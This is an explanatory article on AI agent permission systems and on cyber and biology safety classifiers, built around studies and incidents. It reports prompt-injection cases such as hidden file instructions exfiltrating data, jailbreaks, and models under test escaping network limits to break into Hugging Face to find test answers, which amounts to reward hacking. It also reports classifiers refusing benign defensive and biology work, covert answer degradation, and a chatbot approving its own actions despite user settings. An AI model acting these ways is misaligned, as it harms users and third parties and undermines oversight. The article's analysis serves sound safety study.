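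The estimate counts only the time developers spend answering prompts, not the time the agent spends waiting for answers. If 10 of the 100 daily prompts appear while the developer is in a meeting or working on something else, and each goes unanswered for five minutes, the agent is idle for 50 minutes a day, almost four times as long as the developer spends answering prompts. A developer can't leave the agent working overnight in Manual mode unless their rules cover everything it will need, because the first unanswered prompt stops the work until morning.

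## Alternatives to approving every agent action

Developers have four main alternatives to asking users to approve every action. They can limit what the agent has access to, have a second AI model review its actions, let users write rules in advance, or keep the prompts but show what each action would do.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts what commands can do, so nobody has to judge each one beforehand. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which commands can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. Each limit depends on the other. A hijacked agent with open network access could send the user's private keys to an attacker, and one that could change any file could easily escape the sandbox and get network access.

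The operating system enforces these limits on every program that a command starts. That solves the problem with rules such as `python *`, because a script that tries to delete the user's home directory fails even if the command that started it looks harmless.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. With the same reduction, the developer in the earlier example would get 16 prompts a day instead of 100, and would spend about two minutes answering them instead of 13 minutes. The 84% figure doesn't measure accidents, and an agent in a sandbox can still delete the project it is working on.

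The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic calls the approach safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also runs in a sandbox, with network access off by default. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the limits often block mundane network calls and that some frustrated users turn the sandbox off, the same problem that Zhong and colleagues found in accident reports.

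A sandbox can also have gaps. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, needed access to Anthropic's servers. An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions and an access key in a file in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic now rejects any key that doesn't belong to the user's session.

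Still, a sandbox can prevent harm in some cases where no reviewer would notice anything wrong. In an internal test, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but contained instructions for Claude to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped Claude from sending the passwords.

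Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine for a related reason. Its typical user can't be expected to understand shell commands, so asking them to approve one would offer little protection. But the isolation also prevents employers' security software from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine.

### Automated review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether an action may run. Reading files and editing them in the project folder normally need no review, partly because developers can undo edits with version control. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier unless one of the user's rules already allows or blocks them.

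The original version, which Anthropic described in March 2026, worked in two stages. A fast filter made a yes-or-no decision and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reviewed the action again and reasoned through the case. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

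The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions that an attacker hides in a file or web page can't reach it directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

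The two-stage system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

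Most blocks are probably false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the classifier blocks about eight of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. People would soon learn to ignore a warning that was wrong five times out of six. But when the classifier blocks an action, the agent deals with the false alarm, usually by trying another way, and the user may never notice.

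OpenAI's Auto-review combines a classifier of this kind with a sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Rejected, and the agent found a safer alternative | 4 |
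| Rejected, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, users would have had to answer 720 prompts, which would take about 95 minutes at the 7.9 seconds per decision that Yan measured. Approving nearly everything is compatible with careful review. The reviewer approved 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users approve, but in a separate test it rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which agents overstepped.

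Automated review briefly delays each checked action and uses extra computing power, which some customers pay for. It also takes some control away from users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, criticises how little users can see or change. The survey found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved its own actions, such as drafting an email, even when the user had chosen "Needs approval". Users could stop this only by blocking the tool entirely.

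OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review in a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

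The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it missed. Human review at this level of attention would therefore be a poor backup for auto mode.

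Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, and they may have trusted a test environment to be safe. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. The rate would probably be higher than 13.6% among developers protecting their own files, though how much higher is unclear. It would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier.

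The classifier may also have had an easier task than usual. The dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, and because Anthropic changed only the prompt's text, the commands probably had nothing to do with what the tester had asked for. An agent's real mistakes tend to look like overenthusiastic attempts to help. The 89% catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate on the same sessions, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic doesn't report that rate. The 0.4% from March suggests that auto mode wasn't blocking everything, but it comes from an earlier version and different users.

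Anthropic designed the experiment, sells the product and chose what to publish, so an independent team should repeat it, ideally with developers working on their own code. The gap is still large enough that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result for people who click through prompts quickly, but the experiment provides much less evidence about people who read every command.

### Real sessions and outside attacks

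Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

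This comparison uses real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose 10 out of every 100,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode. If the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions per 100,000, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if, for example, the systems also flag attempts that auto mode blocked. Anthropic doesn't give the share of all sessions that ended in harm, which would show whether the rate of harm differed between the modes.

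Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with no permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the auto mode result. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review,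 which could perform differently.

### How common automated review is

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic says current versions start in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider when someone uses Claude Code interactively in a terminal or VS Code. Exceptions include unsupported older models and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules, and administrators can turn auto mode off. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

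OpenAI has gone less far, making the user the default reviewer in Codex and offering Auto-review as an option. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. Auto-review is much more common inside the company, where sessions using it accounted for most Codex desktop app use by April 2026, measured by the amount of text processed.

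There is less evidence about other developers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval while it worked, and 14 supported written rules. The review found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intentions, though Anthropic had already described auto mode by then. Automated review is the norm at one leading developer and an option at another, but it is too early to call it the industry's default.

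### Rules written in advance

A saved rule lets one decision cover many later actions. A rule that denies the push command is also more reliable than telling the agent "don't push" in conversation. The classifier applies instructions given in conversation, but it can lose them when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

It is difficult to write rules that are broad enough to save work and narrow enough to be safe. Yan's study of non-programmers had three groups. One group decided on every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four plain-language categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The third group had an automated reviewer that never blocked anything itself. It allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the user, including all seven cases of overreach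 (Yan's term for actions beyond the assigned task).

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Advance rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also didn't reliably save time, because people had to set them up first.

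Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action without blocking any useful one, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They could not have known this when they set the rules, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

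It's less clear why people with rules approved more of the prompts they saw. Those who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the people who did get prompts may have been more permissive. But this can't explain the whole difference. When the agent tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people who saw the prompt approved it. Even if the four who didn't see it would all have refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group that was asked about every action. People may relax once they have set up rules, but participants weren't asked why they approved actions.

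Some of this overreach was harmless. About 90% of the people who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and many may have found it helpful. Requests to read private messages were more worrying, and 17 of the 23 participants whose rules led to such a prompt approved it.

Rules for everyday categories also need software that recognises which tools belong in each category. Yan built such a system with an AI model and tested it separately. When a user had chosen "never", it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. AI can also help write rules, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that one rule-generating system missed nearly 30% of the rules needed.

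### Prompts that show consequences

Some requests look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

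The alternative display repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states that the file contains data from the raw invoices. It links that statement to the recorded steps behind it, which the user can check. The record comes from monitoring software, not from the agent's own account.

The researchers compared four displays in a study of 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each display. Everyone reviewed six harmful and six harmless requests.

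| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half and the time per decision doubled between the simplest display and the one organised around consequences. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The displays in the last two rows contain the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organising those facts. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Organising the display around consequences may well help,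 but the study was too small to establish that. This layout also did no better than the log when the harm depended on a sequence of steps.

The monitoring software was more effective when it blocked actions itself. In a separate test with two small open-weight models, 52 and 58 of 120 attacks led to unauthorised actions without blocking, compared with six and seven with it. With blocking, each model completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. If software can detect forbidden data in a file, stopping the transfer may be safer than explaining the problem to a person who might approve it anyway. But this depends on complete records. When some were missing, one model completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks under the cautious version, which also blocked uncertain cases.

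### Why the studies disagree about human review

Depending on the study, people refused anywhere from about one in seven to three in four harmful requests:

| Study | Share of requests that were harmful or unwanted | Share of those that people refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, coding prompts | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% (7 of 18) | 59.6% |
| Yan, requests left after automated review | 70% (7 of 10) | 53.9% |
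| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence display | 50% | 75.8% |

People probably stop reading requests closely in large part because so few are harmful. Reading a request for 30 seconds costs 50 cents for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour. If half of all requests are harmful and reading always reveals which ones, reading is worthwhile when a harmful request would do more than $1 of damage on average. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the average damage has to exceed $500. People who see almost nothing but harmless requests also get out of the habit of expecting trouble.

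Repetition within the session can't explain most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early on. The tasks differed in other ways. Yan's and Hossain's participants knew reviewing an agent was their job, while Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code. Yan's plain-language prompts were also easier to judge than shell commands. None of the three studies varied the share of harmful requests while keeping everything else the same, a test that Hossain and colleagues recommend for future work.

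Because harmful requests were so common in the study, the consequence display also looks more cost-effective than it would be in normal use. It added about 17 seconds per decision compared with the short description. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, reviewing 1,000 requests would take an extra 4.7 hours and prevent 0.3 unsafe approvals. At $60 an hour, each unsafe approval prevented would cost about $900, and users would also wrongly refuse about 190 more harmless requests.

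Automated review could improve these odds by leaving only suspicious actions for people to judge. With the error rates from March and one dangerous action in 1,000, about 17% of the actions that auto mode blocks would be dangerous. Yan's results suggest that filtering isn't enough by itself, because automated review raised the share of prompts about unwanted actions from 39% to 70%, but people didn't block more of those actions. People may also need better information about each action, which is much easier to provide when there are few prompts. At 33 seconds per decision, reviewing all 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take more than six and a half hours, while reviewing the three that reached the user would take less than two minutes.

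## Safety classifiers for cybersecurity and biology

An AI agent can often finish its task another way when a classifier wrongly blocks one of its actions, but a person whose request is wrongly blocked gets a worse answer or none at all. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, knowing that its classifiers would wrongly block many requests.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went at first to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, while Fable 5 was for everyone else. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. When they flag one, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

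### The safety margin

A classifier blocks requests that look more suspicious than some threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and it made Fable 5's much larger than any earlier model's, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

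Suppose that users send 100,000 requests about security and that 100 of them are harmful. The error rates here are invented:

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow margin | 90 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 (2%) |
| Wide margin | 99 of 100 | 9,990 of 99,900 (10%) |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 7,992 more harmless ones, or 888 for each additional harmful request stopped. If a wrongly blocked request costs its user $2 in lost time or a worse answer, the wide margin is worth the cost only if blocking a harmful request prevents at least $1,776 of damage on average. A single serious cyberattack does far more damage than that, but most harmful requests probably never lead to one.

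The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifiers block a wide band of probably harmless requests, a narrow jailbreak may unlock only requests in that band. Anthropic says every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June unlocked only requests in that band.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The average could be that low even if the safeguards triggered for everyone in some fields. For example, if 4% of sessions came from people working in security or biology, and all of those sessions triggered a fallback while no others did, the average would be 4%.

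Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports the results of Anthropic's offensive hacking tests. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on one test and 83.8% on another, while Fable 5 scored zero on both. Fable 5's safeguards evidently work against attacks like those in the tests, but the results don't measure how often they block harmless requests.

### Four categories of cyber use

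After restoring access to Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. In the list, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
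| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
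| Benign use | Fixing known vulnerabilities, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow it, and treat any blocks as probable false positives |

The prohibited list includes some work that Anthropic acknowledges defenders regularly do, such as testing whether an attack can evade detection. Anthropic blocks this work anyway because it can do so much harm and is common in real attacks.

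High-risk dual use is the hardest category for a classifier. A request to break into a bank's test server may read the same whether it comes from the bank's security team or from a thief. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authority, and the text doesn't reliably show either. A better classifier can therefore make fewer mistakes about what a request involves, but it can't verify who sent it.

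### What a fallback costs the user

A user usually loses less when a request falls back to a weaker model than when it is refused. The weaker model may answer a simple question just as well, but it may be almost no help with a task that only the stronger model can do.

Anthropic has since extended fallbacks to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains how they work. The user sees a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material the user never typed can trigger a fallback. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for other software, have to set up fallbacks themselves. If the weaker model's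 own safeguards also block the request, the user gets no answer.

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, but only in the areas where the classifiers' false positive rates are lowest. As of September 2026, these areas included biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that the biology classifiers had a lower false positive rate than the cybersecurity ones.

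Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5 initially gave worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models, without telling them. After an intense backlash, Anthropic replaced this hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Users are less likely to work around a hidden safeguard or switch to another tool, because they don't know the safeguard exists. But someone with a legitimate task may rely on a bad answer, and can't report a false positive they never noticed.

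### Blocking almost all of biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters blocked almost every biology query. Understanding AI gives "What is protein?" as an example of how strict they were.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Harmful and beneficial work in biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. People who want to build a biological weapon can disguise their work as ordinary research. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give such a person capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

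A precise classifier takes time to develop. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude one rather than delay the model by weeks or months, so that people in other fields could start using it. This left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, because their blocked questions went to Opus 4.8, which they could already use before the launch.

The possible damage is also much larger than in most of the cases discussed so far. Suppose a million wrongly blocked questions cost users $2 each. That $2 million total is worth paying if the classifier reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by at least one in 5,000. Nobody can measure a change in probability that small, so the decision is largely a matter of judgement.

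Anthropic released the more precise version on August 7, about two months after launch. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now be able to ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and most coursework. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

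An 85% reduction leaves 150 of every 1,000 fallbacks. The figure doesn't show how many of those 150 are harmless requests, or whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate. Its announcement describes two changes that could have reduced fallbacks, a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and a threshold that lets more requests through.

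Anthropic has since given Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5. It also kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5. Anthropic reports fewer false positives with Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

### Complaints from people who work on security

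The developer Simon Willison found that Fable 5 wouldn't proofread an article about a cyberattack and passed the task to a weaker model. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), he complains that leading American models increasingly limit how much they help people protect software, while Chinese open-weight models appear to have no such restrictions. He thinks the restrictions may be making people less safe.

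Some complaints predate Fable 5. AppSec Santa (2026), a security publication, reports that Claude Code refused to explain how a worm aimed at Claude Code users stole their credentials. The tool linked to Anthropic's usage policy and an application form for verified access. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that the safeguards blocked most of their prompts. Anthropic's form directed the user to request access through Cursor, which did not yet offer it.

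Stories like these show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often, because people who get a useful answer seldom write about it. There is also a good reason not to unblock everyone who claims to be a defender. Soni and Singh, reporting on the attack that Willison wrote about, note that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defense.

### The attack on Hugging Face

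Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried it out.

OpenAI had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers it uses in public products, to find the limit of the models' abilities. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test and searched for them.

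Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset caused one of the company's servers to run the attackers' code. From there, the agents collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

The responders then had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. They wanted to use AI agents for this, and first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The work involved submitting many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

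The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including credentials, within the company's systems.

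The July 16 disclosure didn't name the providers whose models had blocked the work, but Hugging Face named them in a longer report on July 27. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the team had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Before the longer report came out, Willison had assumed that OpenAI's models were among those that refused.

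Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering of malware as benign, so these blocks were errors by its own standard. They were also predictable, because the safety margin requires a request to look very clearly safe, and a file full of real attack commands probably won't, whoever sends it. A fallback from Fable to Opus wouldn't have solved the problem, because the Opus models also refused much of the work.

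The blocks clearly burdened Hugging Face as a defender, though it doesn't say how much time it lost. It was better placed to recover than most victims because it had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself, which a hospital or small business might not have.

Hugging Face had wondered whether the attackers were using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one, but the models belonged to a developer that had turned off its own classifiers for a test. Safeguards on public products therefore could not have stopped them, and the case doesn't show that attackers move to open-weight models when hosted ones block them.

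Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommended that defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves, before they need one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), he argues that responders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code. His business depends on open models, so he is not neutral, but any responder would face the same practical problem.

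### What other models can already do

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said in response to the Hugging Face case that there was no reason to stop American models from doing tasks that Chinese models do easily. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its classifiers are supposed to block the discovery of vulnerabilities only when other widely available models couldn't find them. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

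Anthropic illustrates the principle with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability from 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other model or tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new and would score zero on Anthropic's proposed severity scale of zero to four.

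The harm a block prevents is therefore the difference between what an attacker could do with the blocked model and what they can do with the best alternative. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of success with the blocked model and a 30% chance with an open-weight one, and that a successful attack does $100,000 of damage. If the attacker switches to the open-weight model, the block prevents $10,000 of expected damage. It would prevent the full $40,000 only if the attacker gave up. When open-weight models become as capable as the blocked one, the block prevents no damage, but its false positives do as much harm as before.

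Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports experts' warnings that easily jailbroken open models could match the Hugging Face attack within months. If they are right, a block mostly delays attackers, which is valuable if defenders use the time. Anthropic gives this as the reason for Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations find and fix flaws before attackers had equally capable models.

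The June suspension of Fable 5 shows how a safeguard can add friction while preventing little harm. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

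During the suspension, Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the classifier prevented almost no harm directly. Its main benefit was presumably to help persuade the government to lift the controls, which restored users' access to the model.

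Judging each safeguard against the available alternatives can fail when several developers do it at once. Suppose two companies have equally good models and everyone else's are much worse. Each company can correctly say that its block prevents nothing as long as the other model is available. If both remove their blocks for this reason, attackers gain capabilities that the two blocks together would have denied them. A shared standard could prevent this, and Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. But a standard for hosted models can't restrict open-weight models that people have already downloaded. As Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026) points out, restrictions hold back attackers and defenders alike only if everyone uses models with the same guardrails and nobody tries to get around them.

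Safeguards on a hosted model can still help when an equally capable open-weight model is available. Some attackers won't bother to set up the open-weight model, and those who keep using the hosted one leave records that its developer can examine.

The argument for a wide margin is stronger in biology than in routine vulnerability finding. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5 offers dangerous biological help unavailable elsewhere, an attacker who switches to another model gets much less help. That would change if an open-weight model of similar ability appeared.

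### Trusted access

Trusted access programmes relax the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. These checks provide information that is missing from the text of a request. They also change how many harmless requests a classifier blocks for each harmful one it catches. In the earlier invented example with the wide margin, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks about 100 harmless requests for each catch. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified users is harmful, the same classifier would block about 10,000 harmless requests for each catch.

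Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
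| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and all applicants describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also provide evidence such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report, and confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

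Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can watch for misuse. They also need safeguards against account theft, such as multi-factor authentication, because anyone who stole a verified account would get its extra permissions. Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and warns members that some permitted work may still be blocked.

Some legitimate organisations won't qualify. According to an October version of the same page, Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant operates in and is more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The classifiers may also interrupt malware analysis by people outside the programme, according to the page. Anthropic lists reverse engineering of malware as benign, so work that the classifiers aren't supposed to block may require verification.

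Verification has to happen before an emergency to be much help. In the July version of *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic promised a decision within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday, July 13, it could have expected an answer by Wednesday, while its analysis with GLM-5.2 took hours. Approval also wouldn't have unblocked Fable 5, because the programme then covered only Opus and Sonnet models.

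The programme now includes Mythos models, and people who use Claude through some other companies' tools can apply, which the Cursor user could not do. A separate verification programme gives organisations that do life sciences research more permissive biology safeguards.

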